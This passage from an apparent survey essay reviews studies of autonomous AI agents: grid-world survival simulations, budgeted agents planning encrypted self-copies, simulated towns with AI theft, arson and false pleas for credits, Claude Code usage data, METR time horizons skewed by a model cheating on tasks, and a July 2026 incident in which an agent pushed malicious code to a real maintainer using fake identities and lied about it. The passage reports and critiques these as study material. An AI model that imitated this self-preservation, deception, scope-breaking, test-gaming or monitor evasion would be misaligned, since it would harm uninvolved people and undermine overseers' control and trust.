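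The agent was good at solving the tasks it set itself but poor at choosing them. Over several runs with no assigned task, it wrote a calculator, a password generator, a leap year checker, a prime number checker, a temperature converter, a palindrome checker and several programs for testing square and perfect numbers. Nachkov and colleagues point out that such exercises are common in training data. The training account predicts this result for an agent with no task.

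The variety of the projects depended on the agent's memory. If the agent forgot to record that it had finished a task, it often set itself the same one again. When it wrote yet another number checker, the reason may have been that it had lost the record of the earlier ones, rather than that it had a lasting interest in numbers. Its tasks were most varied when the researchers encouraged it to store each task with the action and the outcome. When a user asked for something more novel, the agent changed its next task to fit, but it didn't save the request and soon lost it.

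The agent also explored the files around it only when the system prompt encouraged this, and then it often got stuck reading the same ones. These are qualitative observations of one small model, and the o3 agent's work on ant trails was much more ambitious. Nachkov and colleagues conclude that models could become good at choosing goals if developers trained them for it.

### Energy, attacks and poison in a grid world

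In *Do Large Language Model Agents Exhibit a Survival Instinct?*, Masumori and Ikegami (2025) simulated agents that had no assigned task but could die. They modelled the simulation on Sugarscape, an artificial society from the 1990s in which simple agents compete for food on a grid. Their version used a 30-by-30 grid and agents that ran on eight different language models. An agent used 2 units of energy to move and 1 to stay put, gained 50 from a food source, and died if its energy ran out. It could also share energy, use 150 units to reproduce, or kill a nearby agent and take its energy. The prompt listed these rules but did not instruct the agents to survive.

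With plenty of food, agents running on GPT-4o-mini reproduced so often that the population grew exponentially. Masumori and Ikegami take this as a sign of an inner drive to reproduce. But agents chose from six actions at each step, one of which was "reproduce", so an agent choosing at random would also have reproduced often once it had the resources to. The paper compares the agents' movements with a random walk but doesn't compare their reproduction with random choice.

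In the harshest test, the researchers placed two agents side by side with 20 units of energy each and no food anywhere. They ran it with the usual prompt and again with the sentence "You are a player in a simulation game" added.

| Model | Attacked | Shared energy | Attacked when told it was a game |
|---|---|---|---|
| GPT-4o | 83% | 0% | 17% |
| Gemini 2.5 Pro | 50% | 0% | 50% |
| Gemini 2.5 Flash | 50% | 0% | 0% |
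| Claude 3.5 Haiku | 0% | 83% | 0% |
| Claude Sonnet 4 | 0% | 17% | 0% |
| GPT-4.1, GPT-4.1-mini, GPT-4o-mini | 0% | 0% | 0% |

All the rates are multiples of one sixth, which suggests six trials per condition, although the paper doesn't give the number. If so, GPT-4o attacked in five of six trials without the extra sentence and in one of six with it. With so few trials, a difference that large would appear about 8% of the time even if the sentence had no effect.

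Masumori and Ikegami suggest that the drop may mean GPT-4o's aggression came from a genuine survival instinct and was not a way of playing a game. The opposite reading seems at least as good, because the extra sentence changed nothing about the energy or the risk of death, so a real drive to survive should have persisted. GPT-4o may have been doing what seemed to fit the story, as other models may have done in the blackmail scenarios. The attack also gained the agent very little, since 20 more units would last at most 20 steps in a world with no food.

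Five of the eight models never attacked in this test, although they had the same freedom as the other three and faced the same threat of death. The paper's conclusion that larger models are more aggressive fits the results poorly, because GPT-4.1 and Claude Sonnet 4 were among those five.

A second test put an assigned task in conflict with survival. The agents had 20 steps to collect a treasure to the north, and in one condition they had to cross poison to reach it. GPT-4o, GPT-4.1-mini and Claude 3.5 Haiku always followed the instruction when the path was safe, but only a third of the time when it was poisoned. GPT-4.1, Claude Sonnet 4 and Gemini 2.5 Pro always followed it, even through the poison.

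The researchers interpret the refusals as self-preservation overriding the task, but an agent that cared only about the treasure would also have had little reason to step on the poison. The agents had read that they would "die soon" after doing so. The three models that always went ahead advanced 6.7 squares on average, compared with 12.7 to 14 on the safe path, so the poison probably killed them before they reached the treasure. To separate the two motives, the experiment would need to give the agent enough time to collect the treasure before dying.

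### Six agents living on a budget

In *OpenLife*, Masumori, Doi and colleagues (2026) took the idea out of simulation by giving six agents real money to spend. They built the agents on OpenClaw, the framework that keeps an agent's identity in editable text files. Two agents ran on Claude Sonnet 4.6, two on Gemini 3.1 Pro, one on GPT-5.4 and one on Gemma 4, which the researchers ran on their own hardware. The study covers about twelve weeks from late March 2026. The agents could use the internet, publish their work, and talk to one another and the researchers on Discord.

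A timer woke each agent at intervals. The scaffold maintained the agent's long-term memory, supplied suggested actions and reflective questions, and deducted each model call from a budget. An agent that used up its budget would stop running, which the researchers treated as death. This setup comes closer than most to the self-maintenance theorists' idea of autonomy, because an agent's earnings and spending could affect whether it continued to exist.

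Masumori and colleagues classified about 10,500 Discord messages to measure how much the agents did on their own initiative. A message counted as a reaction if someone else had written in the previous 15 minutes, and as spontaneous otherwise. In the early weeks, almost all of the agents' messages were reactions. The researchers then rewrote the agents' instructions in late April.

| Before | After |
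|---|---|
| The agent is a "personal assistant" | The agent is artificial life, living in the real world |
| It has "no independent goals" and must not pursue self-preservation, replication, resources or power | Clause removed |
| It stays silent when it has nothing to respond to | Instruction removed |
| Its past conversations carry the labels "Assistant" and "User" | The labels are "Self" and "Other" |

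Spontaneous messages rose steeply afterwards. The main change was in what the agents read about themselves, as in the UK AISI experiment on instructions to act independently. They had already been working without day-to-day direction, so the rise didn't come from reduced supervision. Part of it may also be close to automatic, because an agent told to stay silent when idle will send few messages that count as spontaneous, whatever its goals. The effect of denying the agents independent goals is therefore hard to separate from the effect of telling them to keep quiet. Restoring only the clause that denied independent goals, for half of the agents, would have helped to separate the two.

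Masumori and colleagues are open about most of these problems. They think the new instructions plausibly caused much of the change and say that they can't cleanly separate "emergence from the reframing". They also list other confounds:

- They kept adding processes, sensors and tools during the run, often at the agents' request.
- People created accounts for the agents, repaired failures and carried out changes that the agents had asked for.
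- The agents could find out that they were part of an artificial life project, and several discussed the research, so some of their reflections on themselves may have come from that exposure.

The researchers regard the changes to the system as part of their method, because they wanted to learn what this kind of agent needs to persist. That aim is reasonable for a first attempt, but the changes leave the cause of the increase uncertain.

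### What the OpenLife agents did to stay alive

The agents started with a fixed balance of $600, and none earned enough to keep running before it ran out. From 9 May the researchers paid a basic income of $15 a day. The total number of messages then fell, but the share that were spontaneous stayed high. In mid-June a stranger paid $5 for a book of essays that one agent, sami, had compiled and put on sale by itself. This was the first income any of the agents had earned outside an assigned task.

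Masumori and colleagues blame the scaffold, which didn't yet support sustained self-directed work, and an internet designed for people, with phone verification and CAPTCHAs. They also observe that a model that competently solves problems it is given is "markedly weaker" at finding problems whose solution would keep it running. This is probably the most useful result on autonomy. The agents had freedom, months of memory, a description of themselves as living things and a real prospect of running out of money, yet they became more active without becoming much better at supporting themselves.

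Their record on self-regulation was mixed. Early on, a timer woke an agent every five minutes, so it spent most of its daily budget waking up at night and going back to sleep. The researchers fixed this by lengthening the interval, and only later let the agents set it themselves. But the agents did change other behaviour on their own. When mass posting drew little response, they moved towards more distinctive writing and closer relationships. After one of them ran a command with an access key from an unsolicited email before checking who had sent it, they began recording how far they trusted each contact. Their persistent memory let this correction last beyond a single session.

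The agents came closest to self-preservation with a plan they called the Escape Pod, which required the group to confirm that an agent's host machine had failed before an encrypted copy of the agent could move elsewhere. The researchers saw no attempts to escape containment or seize resources, but they caution that this doesn't guarantee safety, because the agents were closely contained. The plan is weak evidence that freedom alone produces a drive for self-preservation, because by then the agents had read for weeks that they were a form of life, and the researchers had deleted the instruction not to preserve themselves.

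### A simulated town with five sets of inhabitants

Live Science's *AI agents resorted to crime and self-destruction to survive* covered a simulation by the company Emergence AI. *Emergence World* (Akkil, Kokku and colleagues, 2026) describes the simulated town, which has more than 40 locations and over 120 tools for actions ranging from voting at the town hall to punching a neighbour. The researchers ran five copies of the town for 15 days, each with the same ten roles. Four of the towns ran on a single model and the fifth on a mixture.

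Each agent lost energy constantly and died when it had none left. Recharging cost credits. An agent began with three credits and could earn more by presenting its achievements to the other agents, who voted on which of them deserved a grant. It could also receive credits as a gift or steal them.

| Model in the town | Alive at the end | Crimes | Voting |
|---|---|---|---|
| Claude Sonnet 4.6 | 10 of 10 | 0 | 332 votes, 98% in favour |
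| Gemini 3 Flash | 10 of 10 | 683 | Moderate, with real disagreement |
| Mixture of all four | 3 of 10 | 237 | The most votes, but little agreement |
| Grok 4.1 Fast | 0 of 10, within four days | 183 | A few proposals |
| GPT-5-mini | 0 of 10 | Very few | None |

The totals for the Gemini and Grok towns come from reports by Gizmodo and Fortune (2026). Gizmodo complained that the study didn't seem to define a crime. The full paper, which came out after the first announcement, addresses this by counting only punches, thefts and arson that succeeded. Gizmodo also complained that Claude's agents approved almost anything. This criticism seems fair, because the researchers treat more than 85% of votes in favour as a sign of rubber-stamping.

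These agents had plenty of goals. Their prompt gave their ultimate goal as to "live, explore, thrive, excel, evolve and find fulfillment", and stated in capital letters that they would die without energy. It listed punching and intimidating others among the ways to restore their "influence", but also stated that physical violence was criminal. The conflict mediator agent was instructed to "manufacture productive conflict", including through physical confrontation. The arson tool's description called it an extreme criminal act, for use only by a character "driven to destruction, revenge, or chaos". Akkil and colleagues included such tools to create moral dilemmas.

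Most crimes in the mixed town don't fit the headline's claim that agents turned to crime to survive. Only 24 of the 237 were thefts, the one crime that brings in credits for energy. The rest were violence and arson. In the Grok town, five agents had already broken the rules by the end of the first day. This fits poorly with the researchers' view, as reported by Live Science, that the models were inclined to commit crimes because they had ample time to develop distinct personalities.

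The differences between the towns most likely come from the models themselves. All the agents had the same freedom, so autonomy can't explain why one town had no crimes and another had hundreds. The threat of death doesn't explain it either, and it didn't make every model look after itself, since all the agents in the Grok and GPT-5-mini towns died. Akkil and colleagues say that each town's overall character was the same when they repeated the runs, but the published figures come from one run each, so they decline to rank the models. They also used cheaper models, such as GPT-5-mini, rather than each company's best.

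### Lying about credits and copying the neighbours

Claude's peaceful town had the most proven deception. Its agents falsely told others that they had no credits left and needed a donation to avoid shutting down, and the town's records confirmed 18 such messages. The Grok town had four, but all its agents died within four days, so the two towns' daily rates were similar. Akkil and colleagues also warn that a lie told to five neighbours counts five times.

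A false plea for credits is clearer evidence of strategic behaviour than the arson, because it works only if someone else responds to it. Conclusions about conduct can also depend heavily on the measure used, since a count of crimes alone would have made Claude's agents look entirely honest.

An agent's behaviour may also depend on the agents around it. Agents running on Grok broke the rules in 4.6% of their actions in their own town, but in only 0.4% in the mixed town. Akkil and colleagues suggest that the better-behaved majority restrained them. The agents' roles could also explain the drop. Grok played all ten roles in its own town, including the conflict mediator and the resource strategist, whose instructions encouraged confrontation or rivalry. In the mixed town it played only three, including a scientist and a designer of new capabilities. Comparing the same three roles in both towns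 would show how much of the drop came from the other agents.

A Claude agent called Kade changed in the other direction. It committed no violations in 1,826 actions in the Claude town. In the mixed town, after another agent had burned down its home and the library twice, Kade threatened the arsonist once and stole from it twice. This makes sense as retaliation for the arson, but it is weak evidence of a general change in conduct. Kade committed three violations in 4,122 actions in the mixed town, and an agent with that same low rate would have about a one in four chance of committing none in 1,826.

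### What each design gave its agents

All of these agents relied on software to activate them or keep them running, and on a prompt that gave at least some indication of what to do next.

| Study | What the prompt supplied | Memory | Schedule | Scarcity |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Szeider | An instruction to explore a topic of the agent's choice | Full history and notes | Restart after every cycle | None |
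| Nachkov and colleagues | An order to write a task and solve it | A file the agent could write to | One task per run | None |
| Masumori and Ikegami | A list of actions and a warning of death | The last three steps | One choice per step | Energy, with no food in the harshest test |
| Masumori and colleagues | From late April, an identity as artificial life | Months of linked memories and files the agent could rewrite | A timer, later under the agent's control | A real budget, then an allowance |
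| Akkil and colleagues | A role, a goal to live and thrive, and a push to act | Diaries, memories and records of relationships | Repeated turns for 15 days | Energy and credits |

In these studies, the scaffold has to call the model before an agent can act, so "spontaneous" activity means whatever the agent does after a wake-up that someone else scheduled. An agent that wakes every five minutes has many more chances to start a project than one that wakes once a day, even if it is no more inclined to do so.

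An agent's memory limits how long it can pursue a goal it chose itself. Szeider's agents received their full history in each cycle and could finish a project, whereas Qwen3-4B repeated tasks it had failed to record. Running the o3 agent in a scaffold that kept only the last three steps would show how much of its persistence came from its notes.

Scarcity is harder to assess, because most of the studies either always included it or never did. The closest comparison comes from the grid world, where GPT-4o attacked only occasionally when there was food but in most trials when there was none. However, the two settings also differed in the number of agents and the length of the run, and most of the other models didn't attack even when they were starving.

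No study in the table compared agents that needed approval for their actions with agents that didn't. Lee, Bu and colleagues (2026), in *Toward a Science of AI Agent Societies*, argue that researchers should treat autonomy as a setting they can adjust, such as by changing which actions an agent may take or how often the platform checks on it. They expect agents with more autonomy to develop new strategies, form coalitions and depart from norms, but they base this largely on research into human organisations. Emergence World would be a convenient place to vary autonomy, because its software already blocks some tools until an agent meets the conditions for using them.

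Observing agents in public is a poor substitute for such an experiment. Lee and colleagues look at Moltbook, a social network where many AI agents post, comment and vote, and find it difficult to tell from the posts alone whether an agent decided what to write or a user told it to.

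## Usage data and surveys from deployed agents

Companies that sell agents record how long the agents work, how often they stop and how users respond. Unlike the simulated towns and investment funds, these records come from real jobs. But users decide how much freedom to give an agent, and their reasons can affect everything else recorded.

### How long Claude Code works before it stops

Anthropic's *Measuring AI agent autonomy in practice* (2026) draws on millions of interactions from Claude Code, the company's coding agent, and from its public API, which other companies' software uses to call Claude. In Claude Code, the researchers can follow a session from start to finish, but nearly all the work is programming. The API data covers thousands of customers and many kinds of work, but the researchers can't reliably link one request to the next, so they study each tool call separately. An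 agent that edited files overnight through the API would appear in this data as hundreds of unconnected edits.

The researchers timed each turn in Claude Code, from when Claude began working until it finished, asked a question or was interrupted by the user. The median turn lasted about 45 seconds. The 99.9th percentile, which only one turn in 1,000 exceeds, rose from under 25 minutes to over 45 between October 2025 and January 2026. It fell somewhat after mid-January, while the number of users doubled and people returned from their holidays with different work. Nearly every percentile below the 99th hardly changed, so the near doubling applies to a very small share of turns.

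The longest turns grew smoothly, without jumps when new models came out. Anthropic concludes that better models can't be the whole explanation, and suggests that users came to trust the agent and gave it more ambitious tasks while the product improved. That may be right, but users can move to a new model gradually, which would also smooth out a jump.

Turn length is an imperfect measure of autonomy, as Anthropic acknowledges. A faster model finishes sooner even if nobody supervises it more closely. An agent that never asks questions will have longer turns than one that does, even if both have the same permissions. Turn length therefore depends partly on the agent's behaviour, so finding that agents with long turns ask fewer questions would be weak evidence about the effect of autonomy.

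### How supervision changes with experience

Users with fewer than 50 Claude Code sessions let it run without approving any of its actions in about 20% of sessions. Users who had reached 750 sessions did so in over 40%. Experienced users also interrupted it more often, in about 9% of turns, compared with 5% for users with around 10 sessions.

Anthropic's explanation is that experienced users supervise the agent by interrupting it instead of approving each command. A new user who approves every command can redirect the agent at the next approval request, but someone who has turned approvals off has to interrupt it. This makes sense, although Anthropic reports the rates of auto-approval and interruption separately, so the people who turn approvals off may not be the ones who interrupt more. Claude Code also asks for approval by default, so some of the rise in auto-approval may come from people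 who always wanted fewer prompts and took a while to change the setting.

The figures may also reflect which users stay active. The chart of approvals covers people who signed up after 19 September 2025, so anyone with 750 sessions by mid-February had averaged about five a day. Suppose 100 people sign up, and 20 of them turn approvals off from the start while 80 never do. If all 20 become heavy users but only 30 of the others do, the share with approvals off rises from 20% of new users to 40% of heavy users (20 of 50), even though nobody has changed their habits. Following the same people over time would show how much of the rise comes from growing trust.

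Between August and December 2025, interventions by Anthropic's own staff fell from 5.4 to 3.3 per session, while the success rate on their hardest tasks doubled. Greater freedom might have helped the agent succeed, but people also have less reason to step in when an agent is succeeding, which is the reverse causation that Bradshaw and colleagues described.

### When Claude asks for clarification

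The finding closest to self-regulation is that, in a sample of 500,000 Claude Code sessions, Claude asked for clarification more than twice as often on the most complex tasks as on the simplest. On the most complex tasks, Claude asked for clarification in 16.4% of turns and users interrupted in 7.1%, according to the values that Cosmic, a software company, gives for Anthropic's chart. Anthropic takes this as a sign that Claude has some awareness of its uncertainty, but warns that it may ask unnecessary questions or ask at the wrong moments.

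Claude's habit of asking questions doesn't show that autonomy made it more careful. Anthropic trains Claude to ask when a task is ambiguous, so training could have produced the habit regardless of how much freedom users allowed. Product features can also produce questions. In Plan Mode, for example, Claude Code presents a plan for the user to accept before it starts making changes.

Task difficulty also complicates the comparison because it may affect both how much autonomy agents have and how often they ask questions. In the API data, people were involved in 87% of tool calls on the simplest tasks and 67% on complex ones, partly because approving each step becomes impractical when there are many. Harder tasks therefore tend to get less supervision, and in Claude Code the agent also asks more questions during them. Unsupervised agents could ask more questions than closely supervised ones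 simply because their tasks are harder.

Longer tasks also give an agent more chances to ask its user a question. Suppose a simple turn contains 4 tool calls and a complex one contains 20. An agent that asks one question in 8% of simple turns and 16.4% of complex ones would ask about 2 questions per 100 calls on simple tasks and 0.8 on complex ones. It would ask about twice as often per turn on complex tasks, but less than half as often per call.

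Claude rated each task's complexity and sorted the reasons for stopping, and privacy rules prevented the researchers from reading the underlying sessions. If Claude rated a task as complex partly because the agent had stopped to ask about it, the link between complexity and questions would look stronger than it is. When the researchers checked the method on internal data, Claude sometimes reported human involvement where there was none, so the 87% and 67% figures are upper limits.

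The reasons for stopping are also mixed.

| Why Claude stopped | Share of stops |
|---|---|
| To offer a choice between approaches | 35% |
| To gather diagnostic information or test results | 21% |
| To clarify a vague or incomplete request | 13% |
| To ask for passwords or access | 12% |
| To get approval before acting | 11% |

Agents stop to clarify a vague request or seek approval in about a quarter of cases, and these reasons fit the definition of self-regulation best. By contrast, an agent that lacks a password has to stop whether or not it monitors itself well.

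### Independent records of the same agent

*SWE-chat* (Baumann, Padmakumar and colleagues, 2026) describes nearly 18,000 sessions that the Stanford University team collected from programmers who had agreed to publish their logs. The dataset covers eight widely used coding agents, and about 69% of the sessions come from Claude Code. The results for Claude Code can be compared with Anthropic's.

| Measure | Anthropic | Baumann and colleagues |
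|---|---|---|
| Median turn | About 45 seconds | About 20 seconds |
| 99.9th percentile | Over 45 minutes at its peak | 55 minutes |
| Agent asks for clarification | 16.4% of turns on the most complex tasks | 3.0% to 3.2% of turns |
| User interrupts | 5% to 9% of turns, rising with experience | 3.5% to 5.2% of turns |

In both sources, most turns are short and a few are very long. Jellyfish Research's *AI Agent Autonomy* reports the same pattern in a software vendor's records of Claude Code use at other companies, with a median turn of 1 minute and a 99.9th percentile of 94 minutes.

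Anthropic found that Claude stopped to ask questions more often than users interrupted it, while Baumann and colleagues found the opposite. Much of the gap may come from how they counted questions. Baumann and colleagues counted only the times the agent used a dedicated tool for asking the user questions, which misses any question it wrote as ordinary text at the end of a reply. Anthropic had Claude read the sessions and judge, which would catch those questions but might include some stops that weren't requests for help. The 16.4% figure also covers only the hardest tasks. The count of an agent's questions can evidently vary severalfold with the method, so neither figure is a good estimate of how well Claude regulates itself.

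In the Stanford data, the rate of questions was about 3% whether the agent wrote none, some or nearly all of the finished code. The rate also stayed fairly stable from January to September 2026, while the share of sessions in which the agent wrote nearly all the code rose from under 20% to over 50%. This is weak evidence that delegating more work doesn't by itself change how often Claude Code consults people. The evidence is weak because an agent can write all the code under close supervision, and because newer models replaced older ones during those months.

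Code from sessions in which the agent wrote nearly everything introduced 0.47 security flaws per 1,000 lines, compared with 0.15 when people and agents wrote it together. Agents may be less careful when people leave the coding to them. But these figures cover the code that users finally saved, so agents could make the same mistakes in both cases if people who work on the code remove some flaws before saving it.

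The dataset also omits sessions in which the user gave up and discarded everything the agent did. The average success rating was 73.2 out of 100, but Baumann and colleagues calculate that it would be 58.6 if these missing sessions made up 20% of the total and each scored zero. Sessions in which an agent went badly wrong while working alone are among the most likely to be missing.

The sample also changes as it grows. Between the April and September releases, the share of the agents' code that users kept rose from 44.3% to 59.4%. The agents may have improved, but the number of code repositories also more than tripled, and Claude Code's share of the sessions fell from 85% to 69%.

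### How much freedom companies allow

Agents that companies build for their own work often have much less freedom than Claude Code. For *Measuring Agents in Production*, Pan, Arabzadeh and colleagues (2025) surveyed 306 people who build agents and interviewed 20 teams between April and November 2025. Their main results cover the 86 surveyed systems that were in use or in a pilot. Builders of 60 of these systems reported how many steps the agent took before a person stepped in. 68% of the 60 took at most 10 steps, and 47% took fewer than 5. Even with a random sample of this size, the 68% figure would have a margin of error of about 12 percentage points. The sample was not random, because many participants came from the researchers' own professional networks.

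The interviews help explain the low numbers. In 16 of the 20 cases, the team had fixed the order of the main tasks in advance. One agent that helps clinicians get insurance approval always looks up the patient's coverage, then reviews medical necessity, then identifies risks. It decides how to do each part but can't change the sequence. Another agent investigates software failures and writes reports for engineers but can't change the live system. Only one team let its agent explore freely, and it did so inside an isolated environment with strict automatic checks.

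In the survey, teams said they limited their agents' autonomy to make them reliable. Research prototypes took considerably more steps than deployed agents. The behaviour of deployed agents is a poor guide to what the same models would do with more freedom, because companies have already removed many of the opportunities to persist, improvise or go wrong.

These answers date from 2025, and newer usage data show people delegating larger tasks. *The Shift to Agentic AI* (Johnston, Holtz and colleagues) analysed the use of OpenAI's Codex. In the first half of 2026, the number of active users grew more than fivefold, and the share of individual users who submitted at least one task that would take an experienced person over eight hours rose nearly tenfold. More than 10% of users ran three or more agents at once at some point each week. This probably means less supervision per agent, since one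 person can't watch three agents closely, but the researchers didn't measure changes in the agents' behaviour.

People still make most of the larger decisions. In a later study of about 400,000 Claude Code sessions, Anthropic estimated that users made roughly 70% of the decisions about what to do but only 20% of those about how to do it. According to OpenAI's *Research acceleration* (2026), the company's researchers run several agents at once and give them increasingly complex work, but people set the research priorities.

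*From Delegation to Action Approval*, a November 2026 survey of software developers, found that the autonomy they gave agents varied much more between developers than between kinds of work. 57% watched the agent's output and intervened when necessary, and the same share wanted it to pause when instructions were ambiguous. Comparing agents that have a lot of autonomy with agents that have little therefore also means comparing different users, who may write clearer instructions or choose easier tasks.

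### What a time horizon measures

News reports about agents that can work for many hours often rely on a measure from METR, a nonprofit that evaluates AI models. METR's *Task-Completion Time Horizons of Frontier AI Models* defines a model's 50% time horizon as the length of task, measured by how long a human expert takes, that the model would complete half the time. METR paid professionals to do most of the tasks, which are mainly in software, machine learning and cybersecurity. It runs each model six times on each task and fits a curve that can be written as:

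Chance of success = 1 / (1 + (t / h)^β)

Here t is the time a person needs to complete the task, h is the model's time horizon and β is how steeply success falls as tasks get longer. If h is 2 hours and β is 1, the model has an 80% chance of completing a half-hour task, 50% for a two-hour task and 20% for an eight-hour task.

The estimates have grown quickly. The horizon of Claude Opus 4.5 was nearly 5 hours. Cotra (2026) reports in *I underestimated AI capabilities (again)* that the horizon of Opus 4.6, released two and a half months later, was about 12 hours. The 95% confidence interval for Opus 4.6 ran from 5.3 to 66 hours because the tests contained few tasks long enough to challenge the model. METR warns that figures above 16 hours are unreliable with that set of tasks.

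By June 2026, estimates of how long a task an AI agent could complete depended mainly on how METR treated cheating. METR (2026) tested OpenAI's GPT-5.6 Sol, which cheated on the tasks more often than any other public model METR had evaluated. eWeek's *METR Test Finds OpenAI GPT-5.6 Sol’s Long-Task Score Hinges on Scoring Rules* (2026) reports an estimate of 11.3 hours if cheating counted as failure and over 270 hours if it counted as success. Excluding the attempts that involved cheating gave 71 hours, with an interval from 13 to 11,400 hours, according to R&D World. METR doesn't consider any of the three estimates a robust measurement.

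In November, Kinniment, Shetty and colleagues updated METR's tests in *AI R&D-relevant model capabilities are improving rapidly* (2026). Newsroom America's *METR's Updated Time Horizon Plot Shows AI Gains Continue on Verifiable Tasks* (2026) reports that they added much longer tasks and more open-ended ones. Some abilities were still improving exponentially, but models did worse on tasks that need judgement. When METR asked models to design new tests for AI, its staff found none of the designs useful.

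Statistical checks support the trend in time horizons more than the individual figures. *Robustness check of METR's time horizon trend* (ErnestScribbler, 2026) allowed for uncertainty in the human times. The doubling time for horizons changed by less than 10% in every version of the analysis, but a consistent error in the human times could move a single model's horizon by a factor of 2.3 in either direction. *On the estimation and validity of AI time horizons* (Fithian, 2026) found that difficulty for AI hardly rises between 2-minute and 30-minute tasks. Going from 3 minutes to 30 is therefore much easier than going from 30 minutes to 5 hours, although both are tenfold increases.

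The length of task an agent can complete, called its time horizon, also depends on the kind of work. *The Most Important Charts in AI are Wrong* (Naam, 2026) compares an extrapolated horizon of 26.7 hours at 80% success with a horizon of about 12 minutes, 133 times shorter, based on OpenAI's data on its own research. *AI agents ace 79% of training-run checks* (Udinmwen, 2026) reports that OpenAI's agents completed 46% of research tasks that would take a person two to four hours but failed 75% of complex coding tasks in one area.

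### Why a long task need not mean a long run

A horizon of 12 hours refers to tasks that take people 12 hours, not to how long a model can run. METR says agents are typically several times faster than people on tasks they complete, partly because they often write a program in one go. Anthropic compares the five-hour horizon of Claude Opus 4.5 with the 42 minutes of Claude Code's longest turns, and suggests that users give agents less freedom than the agents could handle, though it acknowledges that the two measures aren't directly comparable. An agent that works seven times as fast as a person would finish a five-hour task in about 43 minutes, so at that speed the longest turns show no gap between what agents can handle and what users allow. The much shorter median turn may only mean that most requests are small.

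A long time horizon also doesn't demonstrate goal persistence. An agent can get full credit for a task that takes a person eight hours by writing a correct program on the first attempt, without meeting any obstacles. Another agent might recover from a dozen errors, keep working until it reaches the limit on its run, and get no credit. A model that cheats may be pursuing a high score very persistently, but METR's usual rule counts that run as a failure.

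METR's time horizon is closer to what Bradshaw and colleagues call self-sufficiency, the ability to manage without help. METR tests every model without human help, so its results can't show what happens when supervision changes. If the overnight agent's horizon doubled, its company would have more reason to leave it unsupervised, but still wouldn't know whether doing so changes its behaviour.

### Choice, cause and motive

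Usage records can establish how much freedom people give their agents and, with some agreement on what counts as a stop, how often the agents stop. They are much weaker evidence of whether that freedom changes the agents' behaviour, because people don't grant it at random. Suppose an agent asks a question on 2% of clear tasks and 10% of ambiguous ones, whether or not anyone approves its actions. If 80% of unsupervised tasks are clear, the agent will ask on 3.6% of them. If only 30% of supervised tasks are clear, it will ask on 7.6% of those. Autonomy would then appear to halve the rate of questions, even though it has no effect in this example.

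A developer could avoid this problem by turning approvals off by default for a random half of new users. Suppose 20% of users turn approvals off under the old default and 60% leave them off under the new one, and the agent's questions fall from 10 to 8 per 100 ambiguous requests. The new default would change the setting for 40% of users, so the fall among those users would be about 5 per 100 (2 divided by 0.4). This calculation assumes that the default affects questions only through the approval setting. The estimate would also combine the effect of the freedom itself with the effect of the information the model gets about it from the scaffold.

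An agent's motive is even harder to infer from usage data. An agent that stops may have noticed its own uncertainty, or it may be following an instruction to check in every few steps. Even the highest autonomy scores in Anthropic's API data, which Claude assigned on a scale from 1 to 10, are weak evidence of what an agent is trying to achieve. One group of actions that scored 8.0 consisted of routine checks that computer systems were working, and another that scored 7.6 consisted of sending meeting reminders. These agents act with little human involvement on tasks that someone else chose.

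The same difficulty applies when agents misbehave. Baumann and colleagues report that the research organisation Transluce searched the Stanford logs and found severe evasion of monitoring in 1.9% of sessions. An agent might evade a monitor to hide what it is doing, or because the monitor is blocking a command it needs to finish the job. Both could leave the same commands in the log. To tell them apart, someone would have to rerun the episode with the monitor still observing the agent but not blocking its commands.

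## Incident reports and developers' assessments

Investigators have already rerun one real episode in a similar way, changing the facts the agent was given to see whether its conduct changed. In July 2026, an agent running on Anthropic's Claude Mythos 5 attacked a real software project during a test by the UK AI Security Institute (AISI). AISI and Anthropic each published an analysis in October. AISI (2026) says the effort matters beyond testing because people increasingly leave models to carry out long tasks without supervision.

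Reports like these resemble case reports in medicine. One case is enough to show that something can happen. But people write up cases because something went wrong, so they are a poor guide to how often it happens. A single report is also rarely enough to establish why it happened.

### The July 2026 test

AISI ran seven models as agents, 122 times in total, on two simulated networks that they had to break into to retrieve a protected piece of data. In 10 of those runs, according to AISI's *Incident Report*, an agent acted against real people or organisations on the internet. AISI counted 19 unsanctioned actions, 17 by Mythos 5 and 2 by GPT-5.6 Sol.

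XenoSpectrum's *Anthropic's Claude Mythos 5 Used Fake Accounts to Push Malicious Code* (2026) recounts the worst run. After failing by the permitted routes, the agent guessed that its target used software from a public website and chose a project whose maintainer had nothing to do with the test. It submitted malicious code and used false identities to press the maintainer to accept it. When an outsider warned that the code was malicious, the agent passed this off as an honest mistake and tried to put the code back. The maintainer, a real person unlike the blackmail victims in *Agentic Misalignment*, never accepted the code, and AISI found no evidence of real-world harm. Bot Mutiny's *Claude Mythos 5 Fake Identities in UK AISI Test* (2026) quotes Anthropic as calling the conduct "a severe form of dishonesty".

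In September, Anthropic had assessed four incidents of its own, in which Claude models broke into real systems during cybersecurity tests. The conditions were similar.

| What the agent had | AISI's test | Anthropic's four incidents |
|---|---|---|
| Goal | Retrieve the flag | Retrieve the flag |
| Tools | A computer with security tools, and internet access that AISI allowed on purpose | Similar tasks, with internet access that a configuration error left open |
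| Limits in the instructions | Some systems out of bounds, but no specific rule against deceiving people or using the open internet | A statement that there was no internet access, but no list of permitted targets |
| Safeguards removed | Filters that block cyberattacks | The same |
| Running time | The worst run continued until it reached its token limit | About 10 to 34 hours of active work per run |
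| Approval of each step | None | None |

Some of the persistence came from AISI's instructions. The system prompt included the line "Don't give up if your first approach doesn't work", and the scaffold kept calling the model until the run ended. Mistakes in the setup also contributed. In some runs, the instructions prohibited using the network needed for the intended solution, and Mythos 5 tried to attack the forbidden route in 7 of 10 such runs. AISI doesn't think these factors fully explain the conduct, because agents also left the permitted scope in some runs where they had everything they needed to solve the task properly.

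Anthropic's *An alignment assessment of the UK AISI cybertesting incident* (2026) confirms that Mythos 5 took unsanctioned actions in 9 of its 43 runs (21%). GPT-5.6 Sol did so in 1 of 35 (3%), and the other five models took none in their combined 44 runs. That is only about nine runs each, and a model that misbehaved in one run out of five would still have a 13% chance of completing nine runs without misbehaving. The runs also weren't independent. One agent left public messages offering to cooperate with others on the same challenge, and later agents found and used accounts it had left behind. Some of Mythos 5's nine runs with unsanctioned actions may therefore be continuations of one agent's misconduct.

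### Replaying the attack

Järviniemi, Souly and colleagues (2026), in *Alignment Investigation of Mythos 5's behaviour*, reran the worst episode at AISI with no connection to the internet.

1. They stopped the record just before the agent submitted its malicious code and took the summary that the scaffold had put in place of older text.
2. They corrected wording that misleadingly described real people as simulated.
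3. They added up to 16 clarifications, such as a note that the maintainer was outside the authorised targets and a note that the attack would affect real people.
4. They let the model continue for up to 50 turns while a simulator invented realistic results for its tool calls.
5. Separately, they asked the model directly about the maintainer and the scope of the test.

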